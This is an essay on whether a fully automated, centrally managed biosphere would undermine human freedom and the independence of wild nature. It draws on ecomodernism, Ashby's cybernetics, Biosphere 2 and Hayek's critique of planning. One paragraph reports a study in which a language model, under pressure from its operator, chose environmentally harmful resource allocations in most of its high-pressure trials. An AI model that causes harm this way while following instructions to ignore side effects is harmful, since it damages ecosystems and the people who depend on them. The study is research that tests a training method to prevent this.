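# The liberty argument against a fully machine-managed biosphere

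## The idea of a fully managed biosphere and the argument from liberty

The biosphere is all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil they live in. People already alter most of it, and some writers on conservation and technology conclude that humanity should deliberately take charge of the planet and learn to run it well. Their critics often reply that the attempt would fail. The argument from liberty is a different reply, supported by a more scattered body of writing. It holds that even successful management of the whole biosphere would take something from people and from wild nature that good results would not restore.

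In a hypothetical valley, one automatic system controls everything. It seeds clouds to set the timing and amount of rain. It assigns each field a crop and a sowing date, keeps the wolf population at the size needed to stop deer from stripping the young oaks, and gives every household a quota of fish, timber and water. Nobody goes hungry, no species dies out, and the river doesn't flood. A farmer who wants to try rye on the north slope may ask, but the system has already calculated what would happen, and its decision is final. The same system runs the next valley, so moving there wouldn't free the farmer from its control.

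The valley is under full control, meaning that a manager's decisions determine the state of ecosystems and the use of resources everywhere. The manager may be a machine, an institution or both. Central planning, which allocates resources by one overall plan instead of many separate decisions, is only part of full control, since a ministry could plan every harvest in a country without controlling its wildlife or rainfall.

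Ordinary farming, regulation and conservation control far less than a fully managed biosphere would. A farmer chooses what to sow, but not the weather or what her neighbours sow. An agency that caps the cod catch leaves crews to find the fish and doesn't control how the cod breed. A warden who culls deer in a reserve usually leaves the beetles and fungi alone, and people who dislike the reserve's rules can live somewhere else. Even thousands of such measures, run by people with different aims, leave a great deal that nobody has decided. Full control would leave nothing undecided, and people who disliked its rules would have nowhere else to live.

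### The case for managing the planet

The case for planetary management usually starts from damage already done. In the Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), eighteen scholars, writers and campaigners point out that people use about half of the planet's ice-free land, and that populations of many mammals, amphibians and birds had shrunk by more than 50 percent in forty years. Erle Ellis, an ecologist and a signatory, had earlier told readers that they lived on a "used planet" and should get over it, in a passage that Wuerthner, Crist and Butler (2014) placed at the start of *Keeping the Wild*, their anthology of essays against planetary management. On Ellis's view, leaving the biosphere alone is no longer an option, because people are already changing it by burning fuel and clearing land, so they should manage it carefully. Stewart Brand, another signatory, had written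 in the 1960s, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Tom Butler, who introduces the anthology, notes that some advocates seem to revel in this role while others accept it with regret.

The manifesto's main proposal is decoupling, which its signatories define as raising human well-being while the resulting environmental harm grows more slowly or falls. People would need less land because they would farm more intensively, live in cities and use dense energy sources such as nuclear power. "Nature unused is nature spared," the signatories write. As precedents, they note that the land needed to grow an average person's crops and animal feed fell by half over the half-century from the mid-1960s, and that forest covers about 80 percent of New England today, up from about 50 percent at the end of the nineteenth century. They also don't think earlier peoples had less impact on nature.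 They say a North American population of at most two million hunted most of the continent's large mammals to extinction.

The Breakthrough Institute manifesto also argues from freedom. Roughly half of the US population worked the land in 1880, and less than 2 percent does now. The manifesto counts this change as liberation from hard labour, and it credits modernisation with giving women more control over their fertility. People who don't have to gather firewood or fear the next drought have more choices. Near the end, the manifesto adds that its signatories value democracy, tolerance and pluralism "in themselves", as well as for their effects. An objection from liberty therefore appeals to something the signatories already accept, at least where people are concerned.

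None of this amounts to full control. The signatories want people to use some land very intensively and let much of the rest go wild. In *Ecomodernism*, three of them (Ellis, Lynas and Nordhaus, 2023) still write of a better future "for people and the rest of life". Getting from there to the valley takes a further thought, and David Ehrenfeld, a biologist and critic of management, supplies the material for it. His essay in the anthology of Wuerthner and colleagues lists what a "completely managed Earth" would have to handle: food, energy, climate, accidents, damaged ecosystems, water, the size of the human population and relations among nations. He observes that adjusting one of these must not upset the others. If he is right, separate managers with separate remits will keep undoing each other's work, and a single system that sets all the variables together begins to look like the remedy.

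### Freedom, autonomy and value

What the villagers lack depends on what one means by freedom. Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes it as the number of doors open to a person. Whether she wants to go through them is irrelevant, because otherwise a slave could become free by learning to want nothing her master forbids. A villager who has never thought of sowing rye is as unfree to sow it as the farmer who asked. For the same reason, freedom is different from happiness, and everyone in the valley could be content but unfree.

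Positive freedom is being able to direct one's own life. The encyclopedia's example of someone who lacks it is a driver whom nobody stops from turning left or right, but who chooses her route because she craves cigarettes and will probably miss a train that matters to her. Isaiah Berlin, who made the distinction famous in a 1958 essay, feared that rulers could use the positive sense to claim that people are free when they follow the plan their rational selves would choose, and that wise governors know which plan this is. The valley's operators could defend the system this way, since its forecasts are better than any villager's. Later defenders of positive freedom, including John Christman, avoid this problem by asking how a person came to have her desires rather than whether the desires are correct.

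Non-domination is not being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. Philip Pettit and the philosophers around him illustrate its absence with a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone but could interfere at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* also contains the reverse case, a community whose publicly known, non-arbitrary rules regulate life down to the tiniest detail. Its members have no master but hardly any choice. The valley might have either problem without the other. If engineers can overrule the system at will but seldom do, the villagers keep their choices only as long as the engineers allow it. If published rules bind both the engineers and the system, and the rules cover every furrow, the villagers have no master but still cannot sow rye.

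A person is autonomous when she governs herself by motives that are her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom generally concerns a person's ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic. A prisoner may therefore keep much of her autonomy, and manipulation may take it from a shopper who is free to go where she likes. The autonomy of nature is a thinner idea, meaning that natural things and processes are independent of outside control. A river that cuts its own bed is autonomous in this sense without having to deliberate.

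Full control would take two things from people in particular, coping and evolving. Coping means using one's own judgement, skill and effort to meet the conditions one faces, as when a family decides which field to give up in a dry year. Evolving means changing over time, biologically or culturally, in directions that no one has set, as when a dialect, a cuisine or a gene pool drifts.

Whether such losses matter apart from their results depends on the distinction between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value for what it brings about, and final value for its own sake. Exercise is good because it promotes health, and health perhaps because it lets people enjoy their lives, but these reasons must eventually end in something good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces William Frankena's long list of such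 goods, which includes freedom, experiences of achievement, and adventure and novelty. The list doesn't prove that freedom has final value, but it shows that the idea is familiar. The argument from liberty depends on that idea, because a good enough manager could supply most of what freedom is useful for, including the discoveries people make when others leave them to experiment.

Wild nature raises an extra difficulty because wildness is a relation, or the lack of one, between a place and the people who might have interfered with it, and philosophers long assumed that anything valuable for its own sake must owe that value to its internal features. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that this assumption is mistaken. Their examples include a dress that may be valuable for its own sake because Princess Diana owned it and, from John O'Neill, a wilderness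 valuable because humans have not touched it. If they are right, two valleys could match tree for tree and still differ in how valuable they are for their own sake, because a manager had arranged only one of them. They show only that valuing wilderness in this way involves no confusion, and leave open whether anyone ought to do so.

### The argument and its two versions

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

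1. Under full control, the manager's choices settle how things turn out.
2. People thereby lose the freedom to cope and to evolve, and wild nature loses its independence.
3. This loss is bad even if every other outcome is as good as it would have been without full control, or better.
4. The loss is weighty enough to justify refusing full control, or limiting it.

One can dispute premises 1 and 2 without any view about value, for instance by holding that a sensible manager would leave the farmer her north slope. A hedonist would reject premise 3, because if pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake, a loss of freedom that doesn't reduce anyone's pleasure, now or later, isn't bad. Someone could also accept premises 1 to 3 and still think the loss is small enough that people would sensibly trade it for an end to floods.

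The argument has a modest version and an extreme one. The modest version treats the loss of freedom as a pro tanto reason against full control, meaning a reason that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a woman who breaks a promise to meet a friend because she is driving an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but she owes the friend an explanation because the promise still counted. On this version, whether full control is justified depends on the benefit, which could be as large as ending a famine or as small as a slight increase in the food supply. The extreme version is absolute and holds that no benefit could ever justify full control. This is hard to maintain, because if full control were the only way to keep most people alive, the absolutist would have to let them die to preserve a freedom they could not use once dead.

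Premise 4 requires only the pro tanto version and a judgement that the weight is large. Even a fierce opponent of planetary management can accept this version without a stronger one. In his introduction to the book by Wuerthner and colleagues, Butler grants that if people had to choose between becoming good at being godlike and remaining inept and toxic to other life, they should choose the former. He thinks this is a false dilemma because people could also lower their numbers, scale down their economies and domesticate less of the planet. His disagreement is therefore partly about which alternatives exist, and someone who saw fewer alternatives could share his values and still choose the manager.

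The argument from liberty is easy to confuse with the objection that control would fail. Ehrenfeld's essay argues at length that it would. He holds that nobody has the technology to run the planet smoothly, and he cites interventions that misfired. In China, for example, farmers who planted cotton with a gene for an insect-killing toxin sprayed less, and a different pest multiplied twelvefold. Better technology would answer Ehrenfeld's objection but might well strengthen the argument from liberty, because the more reliably a system hits its targets, the less anyone else's choices can alter. A critic also cannot press both objections at full strength against the same system, because where control fails, the manager's choices have not settled the outcome, and premise 1 is to that extent false.

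Critics don't separate the objection that managing the biosphere would damage it from the objection that managing it would be illegitimate. Butler quotes a verse by Lao-Tzu in which those who tinker with the world spoil it, then immediately calls the domestication of the Earth an "illegitimate claim on power" and the humans behind it usurpers. The charge of usurpation would apply even if those humans managed the Earth well.

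No one text seems to contain all four premises, and the writers who supply them disagree about what must stay free. The economists Friedrich Hayek and Herman Daly were concerned with people under a single economic plan, Berlin and Pettit with rulers and subjects, and the philosopher Ned Hettinger with the independence of natural things. The conflict is sharpest in *The Reaches of Freedom* (2015), a reply to the ecomodernists by Eileen Crist, one of the anthology's editors. Crist argues that the freedom they promise all people rests on the domination of most other life. She cites industrial farming, which strips whole regions of their native species, and feedlots, which deprive animals of their natural life cycles. To stop mass extinction, she wants humanity to reduce its population, shrink the global economy and leave large stretches of land and sea as habitat, which she acknowledges would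 significantly limit human freedoms.

A defender of negative freedom could object to Crist's programme and to the valley on some of the same grounds. Premise 2 combines a human loss with a natural one, but a person may accept either half alone. Someone who cares only about human freedom could accept every forest becoming a garden, provided that many separate gardeners did the work and could change their minds, while someone who cares only about the independence of wild nature might accept strict rule over people if that were needed to protect it.

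## How complete automatic control of ecosystems would work

Whether a manager's choices could determine outcomes across the biosphere is partly an engineering question. To keep a valley's wolves at a target number, the system would have to count them, predict how many pups will survive the winter, compare the forecast with the target, decide whether to cull, send a machine or a warden to carry out any cull, and count again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and a thermostat runs a very simple one. Full control would need a loop for every population, river and harvest, and the loops would have to work together.

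In 2026 machines perform parts of this cycle, mostly sensing and forecasting, and people connect the parts. No system appears to run the whole cycle for any wild ecosystem.

### The steps of the control loop

Sensing is the most advanced part of automatic control. Vega (2026), in *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse*, describes software that searches satellite images for fires, deforestation and changes in land cover quickly enough for authorities to respond. On the ground, automatic cameras and microphones record animals, and software sorts the recordings by species. These instruments detect what is large, loud or visible from above. No comparable system monitors the soil fungi and bacteria that oaks depend on, and taxonomists have yet to name most species on Earth.

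A faster computer would not make up for missing observations. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, showed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a regulator can do no more than its channels of information allow. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, and it takes a million bits a day to describe how each one can manoeuvre. The general's ten signallers can send him a total of 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of what he would need to counter every move. Friedrich Hayek made a closely related objection to economic planning, that planners cannot gather what scattered producers know.

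The system must also predict the effects of its own actions. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits this thesis in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory. Weather models come closest to meeting the requirement. The European Union's Destination Earth programme runs digital twins, which are simulations kept up to date with new observations, and its first two deal with extreme weather and adaptation to climate change. Vega credits machine learning with advances in simulating the atmosphere and the ocean. Physicists have long known the equations that govern air and water, but no such equations predict which beetle will move to a new host tree, or what the deer will eat once the beetle has killed the old one. A system managing all living things would therefore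 have to work from much rougher models.

The system also needs an objective. Ashby assumes throughout his book that somebody or something outside the regulator has already set the goal. A cat's body requires it to keep dry and a fish's body requires it to keep wet, but nothing comparable determines how many wolves a valley should have. Managers today mostly work with narrow targets, such as a catch limit or a minimum flow in a river. Nobody has written an agreed objective for a whole ecosystem, and Vega warns that treating the climate crisis as a problem to optimise can hide the political choices in it. Ashby also separates the regulator from the controller who gives it its target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller decides the outcome whatever disturbances arrive, so the better the machine manages the valley, the more power goes to whoever sets its targets.

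Language models have recently begun to play a part in the decisions themselves. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, list forestry, mines, rivers and farming among the areas where such models may now make or carry out decisions. They asked several openly available models to divide a quota, such as timber or water, between a source that would do harm and one that would not, at six levels of pressure. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made harmful choices in 70 of 300 decisions. It made none at the four lowest levels, which included a threat of shutdown, but 30 in 50 at the fifth, where it was told to ignore side effects, and 40 in 50 at the highest. After further training on documents about how people and living systems depend on each other, the same model made no harmful choices in 300 decisions. On a separate multiple-choice test, it still chose badly in about 64 percent of irreversible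 cases at the two highest levels.

Northen and Wang were testing their own training method, using written scenarios rather than a real forest, with one run for each model. Still, the ecological facts stayed the same at every level while the operator's instructions changed, and the untrained model's choices followed the instructions, so a system like this in the valley would be only as careful as the people instructing it.

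Automated action in the field lags well behind automated advice. Engineers in Queensland have built an underwater robot that recognises coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish and kills them by injection. Another group's remotely operated robot stuns and collects lionfish, an invasive predator in the western Atlantic. Each machine removes a single conspicuous kind of animal, one at a time. Cloud seeding can at best draw somewhat more rain or snow from clouds that already suit it, which is far from controlling when and how much falls. Proposals for wider automation often keep people involved. Labrou and Montsenigos's *In the Garden of Anthropos* advocates collaboration between people and AI to extend conservation. In 2017, Bradley Cantrell, Laura Martin and Erle Ellis imagined a "wildness creator" that would manage a landscape without people, but it remains a thought experiment.

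Finally, the system has to detect and correct its errors. A thermostat does this in minutes, but mistakes in planting an oak wood may not show for a century. In the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996), the ecologist C. S. Holling called ecosystems "moving targets" with several possible futures that nobody can predict, and concluded that management has to be flexible and experimental. In adaptive management, managers treat each policy as an experiment and revise it when the results come in.

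Experiments require managers to try different things in different places and let some go wrong, which conflicts with holding everything steady. Ashby points out that a good regulator hides disturbances by keeping them from affecting the outcome. Someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell whether the day is hot. The villagers might likewise live through the worst drought in a century without knowing it.

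### The law of requisite variety

Even with perfect sensors and models, a manager may fail because it can do too few things. Ashby analysed this as a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator. The disturbance sets the row of a table, the regulator chooses a column after observing the row, and the letter in that cell is the outcome.

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
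| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

To produce outcome *a*, a regulator responds to disturbance 1 with β, disturbance 2 with α and disturbance 3 with γ. It could instead produce *b* or *c* every time, so its control is complete.

Ashby then considered larger tables, assuming that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Under this assumption, the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, so keeping the outcome constant requires a separate response for each disturbance. A regulator with 50 responses can steer at most 50 disturbances to any one outcome. If 1,000 kinds of disturbance occur, at least 1,000/50 = 20 different outcomes remain, whichever responses the regulator uses. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

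Ashby usually measures variety, the number of distinct possibilities, on a logarithmic scale. The rule then becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

The example gives 9.966 − 5.644 = 4.322 bits, and 2 to the power 4.322 is 20. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Because it is a theorem about tables, no new device could refute it.

But ecosystems need not resemble Ashby's strict table. Deep soil soaks up both light and heavy rain, so the manager need not respond differently to them. Ashby allowed for this by letting each outcome appear up to *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to *r*/(*kc*). With *k* = 4, the 1,000 disturbances and 50 responses leave at least 5 outcomes instead of 20, and with *k* = 20 a single outcome becomes possible. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this buffering in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of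 Requisite Variety*. They reject the popular version of the law, which says that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

Nobody has counted the disturbances, responses and buffers of a real valley, so Ashby's law of requisite variety gives no figure for one and doesn't prove full control impossible. Ashby applied the law to dictators, writing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, but he left the claim to be tested later. A machine manager would escape the limit of one man's capacity by adding processors, sensors and robots.

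The remaining outcomes might also all be acceptable. If any number of wolves from 40 to 60 is acceptable, the valley's system needs fewer responses than if there must be exactly 50. But then the weather, the deer and the wolves determine the exact number, and to that extent the manager does not control the outcome.

A manager that allows only one outcome can match its responses to the disturbances by adding responses until it has 1,000, or by making what it governs less varied until only 50 kinds of disturbance are left. It might replace a mixed wood with one species of tree, straighten the river, or forbid farmers to choose their own crops. Ashby observes that what counts as noise on a telephone wire depends on the listener, since an engineer measuring the electrical equipment will regard the conversation as noise. Similarly, a farmer's plan to grow rye is a disturbance to the manager. So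 is a new dialect word for a field, if the system has to recognise it, or a beetle's inherited resistance to a pesticide. Forbidding rye will often be easier than accommodating it, so even a manager that is not designed to restrict farmers has a reason to take the choice away. Buffers are less restrictive, because a village with a full granary can get by if a field of rye fails.

### Cases in which managers suppressed variation

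Reducing variety has often gone badly. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argue that when managers narrow an ecosystem's natural range of variation, it loses resilience, which is roughly the amount of disturbance it can absorb before it collapses or turns into something else. The control usually works at first. Agencies then cut back research and monitoring, concentrate on efficiency and lose touch with the ecosystem, while businesses invest as if the control would last and demand more of it. They also argue that this style of management assumes problems are clearly bounded and fairly simple, with effects in proportion to causes, which is often untrue in nature.

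Forest fire is the best-known case. In the 1930s the director of the US National Park Service declared people who caused forest fires guilty of "murder", and from 1935 the Forest Service aimed to have every fire under control by ten o'clock the next morning. In dry pine forests, where frequent light fires had cleared away dead wood and saplings, putting out each fire left more fuel for the next, so fires that escaped control burned hotter and reached the treetops more often. The Yellowstone fires of 1988, which critics of suppression often cite, are a more doubtful example. They spread across more than a third of the national park, but large fires had burned much of its high forest at intervals of centuries before anyone suppressed them, and that summer was exceptionally dry. American agencies now light some fires on purpose and let others burn.

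German foresters replaced mixed woods with a single species of conifer to get more timber. The first generation often grew very well. James Scott, the political scientist whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) made the case famous, quotes a forester's estimate that production then fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, reproduces Scott's account of how foresters tried, with mixed results, to repair the damage while keeping the single species of tree. They put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees that had sheltered owls and woodpeckers, raised ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after, and reintroduced several species of spider. Cox treats this as an example of lock-in, in which managers respond to the damage done by control with more control.

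Cox thought scholars had stated Holling and Meffe's theory too loosely to test, so he set out to combine it with the work of Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson. The works he combines illustrate failures of central management but don't provide a sample for calculating how often it fails. Cox uses "command and control" to mean a problematically large degree of central control, so failure is partly built into his definition. He also mentions the possibility that managing for one thing preserves much else, which is the assumption behind protecting a habitat for the sake of a single species under the US Endangered Species Act. Local users and private companies can lock themselves into bad practices too, and Holling and Meffe grant that people benefit from a good deal of control over nature.

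The American and German foresters each pursued one simple goal, with few measurements and few tools. Their record is good evidence against a manager like that, but weaker evidence against one that tracked thousands of variables and had a response ready for each. This more capable manager could also adopt Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule", which is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation so that the system stays resilient.

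### Biosphere 2 and the limits of evidence from failure

Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in the Arizona desert, is probably the most ambitious attempt to build and run a miniature biosphere. Its 1.27 hectares held a rainforest, a small ocean, a marsh, a savannah, a desert, a farm and living quarters, with thousands of plant and animal species. Eight people lived inside from September 1991 to September 1993. Sunlight came through the glass, and a utility plant outside supplied electricity, heating and cooling.

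Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, reports that oxygen fell from the normal 20.9 percent to about 14.4 percent in some 475 days. By then the residents could hardly climb stairs, and the operators had to bring in oxygen from outside. Organisms, mainly soil microbes, were using oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. They also gave off carbon dioxide, but far less of it built up in the air than the missing oxygen implied. This puzzled the investigators until they found that the building's exposed concrete had been absorbing it.

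The designers had chosen the soils, the species and the concrete, but they did not foresee how these would interact. They detected the fall in oxygen only because the building was so well sealed. Dempster estimated that it leaked less than 10 percent of its air a year. That is about what a single hole 19 millimetres across would let through, though the structure had some 80 kilometres of caulked joints. His simulations suggest that a leak of 1 percent a day would have hidden the fall in oxygen. An ordinary valley constantly exchanges air, water and animals with its neighbours, so a manager there could miss a similar slow change for years.

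The readings don't prove that every attempt would fail. They come from one building with one mixture of soil and plants, and a second crew stayed only from March to September 1994. The investigators identified the cause, and soil with less organic matter would have slowed the loss. Biosphere 2 also had far more soil relative to air than the Earth does. It held about 30 million kilograms of soil in 200,000 cubic metres of space, or roughly 150 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of air. Over an ordinary field, the air weighs about ten tonnes per square metre, several times as much as the top metre of soil. An imbalance that took months to endanger the residents would therefore take far longer to matter outdoors. Biosphere 2 also did not test automatic control, because people made the main decisions.

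*Biosphere Theatrics*, a post on Do the Math, a blog about the limits of growth, argues that the experiment proves the job is impossible, because only species that have evolved together over very long periods can form a lasting ecosystem. The post also cites the deaths of all the pollinators and most of the vertebrates, which are a more serious sign of trouble than the oxygen problem. However, the failure of one design doesn't show that every other design would fail.

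All these failures support an objection based on outcomes, and each suggests an improvement, such as leaner soil, more kinds of tree or letting some fires burn. A manager with these improvements would leave some variation alone because the valley needs it to stay productive. It would have no such reason to allow variation the valley doesn't need, and one field of rye on a north slope is unlikely to affect the valley's resilience. Anyone who objects on grounds of liberty has to explain what is wrong with refusing the farmer her rye when the harvest, the river and the wolves would do just as well without it.

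## Why one plan for all resources restricts people

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek argues that whoever controls all economic activity controls "the means for all our ends". This gives a reason to think that refusing the farmer the north slope for her rye is a serious restriction, even though she could eat wheat instead. A farmer with her own field and seed need not tell anyone why she wants rye. She may miss her grandmother's bread, or hope to pay for a wedding. If one authority allocates all the land, seed and water, she has to state her purpose and get it approved, so the authority judges the bread and the wedding as well as the crop.

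In a market, other people's wants would also limit her, and the slope might cost more than she has. Hayek admits that the price of getting what one wants is often cruelly high. He thinks a high price still differs from a refusal, because land can be expensive without anyone disapproving of rye, and because she can give up something she cares about less to pay for it. This doesn't help someone who has nothing to give up, but Hayek would say that such a person lacks power or wealth, not freedom. By his definition, the people whom the Breakthrough Institute's manifesto describes as liberated from farm labour only became richer. The definition is narrow, but a reader who rejects it can still accept the point about permission, because even a rich farmer in the valley would have to ask for it.

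### One ranking of everybody's ends

Whoever draws up a plan for all resources must choose between conflicting ends, such as using a stream for barley, trout or a sawmill. Hayek observes that this takes a "complete ethical code", a scale that ranks every need of every person. No society has such a code. People share some rules, such as those against theft, but pursue different ends without agreeing which matter more. An angler and a miller can live side by side for decades without agreeing on what trout are worth, until a single plan for the stream requires them to agree.

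People may agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on any particular plan. Hayek compares them to people who commit to travelling together before agreeing where to go, and who may all end up on a journey most of them don't want. Every member of a parliament might prefer some plan to none, yet each proposed plan might fail to win a majority against having no plan. The members can't sensibly vote on each clause separately either, because a vote for more barley changes how much water is left for the trout. Hayek expects them to hand the planning to experts, who will inevitably "impose their scale of preferences on the community".

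He adds that nobody can imagine more than a small part of what other people need, and that planners would sort people into a few standard categories to keep the task manageable. A machine might do better on both counts, because it could record what each villager wants and how badly. But it would then have a separate ranking for each villager, and would still have to combine them into one before it could allocate the stream.

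Hayek also predicted that comprehensive planning would lead to dictatorship. He argued that a state which directly controls more than half of national income indirectly controls almost the whole economy, and gave the example of Germany in 1928, where an official estimate put the share at 53 percent. Later history is evidence against the second claim. Several European governments now spend around half of national income, yet their citizens change jobs, buy what they like and vote governments out. Much of the money goes on pensions and benefits that recipients spend as they choose, and none of these governments has a single plan for everything. Hayek's reasoning about rankings is therefore better as an objection to complete planning than as a forecast of where partial planning leads.

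### A plan for 100 hectares

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, found a practical way to calculate the best plan once somebody has chosen the goal. Pendergrass and Vettese recount in *Planning An Eco-Socialist Utopia* that engineers at a plywood factory asked him in the late 1930s how to get the most plywood out of machines that worked at different rates. The usual method would have needed more than a million equations. Kantorovich devised another and solved the problem in an afternoon with pen and paper. His method, linear programming, finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity within fixed limits. It requires that everything grow in proportion, so that twice the barley needs twice the water.

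Suppose that part of the valley has 100 hectares of land and 320 units of water. A hectare of crops uses 5 units of water and a hectare of marsh uses 2. If *C* is the number of hectares under crops and *M* the number under marsh, the limits are

*C* + *M* ≤ 100 (land)

5*C* + 2*M* ≤ 320 (water)

and neither number can be negative. The planner also needs a value for a hectare of each, *p* for crops and *q* for marsh, and then looks for the plan with the highest total, *pC* + *qM*. In a problem of this kind at least one best plan always lies at a corner of the range that the limits allow. This range has four corners: nothing at all, 64 hectares of crops and no marsh, 40 of crops and 60 of marsh, or 100 of marsh and no crops. The machine only has to compare their totals.

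| Value of a hectare of crops to a hectare of marsh | Crops | Marsh | Total value | Left over | Value of one more hectare | Value of one more unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 40 | 60 | 140 | nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 to 1 | 64 | 0 | 192 | 36 hectares | 0 | 3/5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 120 units of water | 2 | 0 |

The land, the water and the arithmetic are the same in every row. Only the relative value of crops and marsh changes, and depending on that value, the marsh covers 60 hectares, disappears or covers all the land. No sensor can measure how many hectares of marsh a hectare of barley is worth, so somebody has to decide.

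The last two columns show how much the best total would gain from slightly more land or water. Economists call these figures shadow prices, because they work like prices even though nobody has traded anything. They also depend on the chosen values. The shadow price of water is zero for a planner who rates marsh twice as highly as crops, because the marsh cannot use all the water. It is three-fifths for a planner who rates crops three times as highly as marsh. A planner therefore can't use shadow prices to discover the right values, because the values are needed to calculate the prices.

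The example also shows that Hayek required more agreement than a plan strictly needs. Any ratio between 1 to 1 and 2.5 to 1 gives 40 hectares of crops and 60 of marsh, so villagers whose values differ within that range would want the same plan. Three villagers with the three sets of values in the table would each have a different favourite, but they could still choose a plan by voting, because two of them prefer the mixed plan to all crops and two prefer it to all marsh.

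Voting works less well when people disagree about more than one thing. Suppose one villager ranks bread first, then timber, then owls. A second ranks timber first, then owls, then bread, and a third ranks owls first, then bread, then timber. Two of the three prefer bread to timber, two prefer timber to owls, and two prefer owls to bread. Each option loses to another, so the result depends on which pair the chairman puts to the vote first. A plan for a whole biosphere would have to settle thousands of such questions at once.

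### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

The example gave the planner the number of hectares, the amount of water and the needs of each crop. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, grants that with all this information and known preferences, the problem of finding the best use of resources would be "purely one of logic". He objects that no planner ever starts with all this information. The farmer knows that the spring on the north slope runs late in the year and that her neighbour's tractor stands idle on Tuesdays. Hayek's own examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. Such facts are often out of date by the time they reach an office, and the office's statistics combine fields that differ in ways that matter to the person ploughing them. He concludes that the planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

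The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thinks he can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing about the closure. Hayek says that even a single mind with all the facts would need "rates of equivalence", numbers that express how scarce each thing is relative to its uses. These are the figures in the last two columns of the table. Planners and their critics therefore agree that an economy needs something like prices, but they disagree about whether planners can calculate them instead of finding them through trade.

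That dispute, the socialist calculation debate, began in 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories and land there would be no market for them, and so no prices for comparing ways of producing things. In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Hayek's 1945 essay moved the argument from how to do the calculation to how planners would get the facts they needed.

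Hayek's point about knowledge is about efficiency. It gives the valley's manager a reason to let the farmer use what she knows, but that reason would disappear if the manager learned it too. The objection about rankings would remain. The two arguments overlap because Hayek counts the importance of people's ends among the things that only they know. A machine could perhaps work out from the farmer's behaviour how much she wants rye, but it would still have to decide how much her rye should count against somebody else's marsh.

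### Whether AI changes the calculation debate

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could remove much of the advantage of knowing local conditions first-hand. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. They suggest that the executive can now know more than the shopkeeper by using software that analyses Walmart's sales data. They expect AI to turn more and more local know-how into data that a firm can copy and send to its headquarters, and to process far more of that data than a human manager could.

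Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, like a chain with two cafés. Each party decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and later they bargain over the proceeds. If a manager can't transfer her knowledge, the cafés do better when the managers own them, because ownership strengthens a manager's hand in the bargaining and so gives her a reason to keep learning. If AI can transfer the knowledge, what matters is how much the cafés gain from coordination. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the ordinary return she could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce more whenever

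λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could obtain a fifth of the return alone, for example, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 percent.

Wolves, deer and oaks affect one another much more than cafés do. If the model applied to ecosystems, λ might be very high, and the case for a single manager would be stronger than it is for a restaurant chain. But the model measures only how much the parties produce, and it assumes that the AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, Goldfarb agrees that the possibility of centralised power deserves attention.

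Others doubt that AI can remove the difficulty. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) restates Hayek's position in a strong form, in which the nature of knowledge makes decentralisation necessary whatever tools the planner has. How much of a farmer's knowledge a machine could record is a question of fact, and the answer probably differs between the soil moisture on her slope and her feel for when to cut the hay. A machine manager that learned farming from farmers could also eventually leave no knowledgeable farmers to learn from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people who get sufficiently accurate advice from AI may cut back their own learning so far that the general knowledge they used to build up together eventually vanishes.

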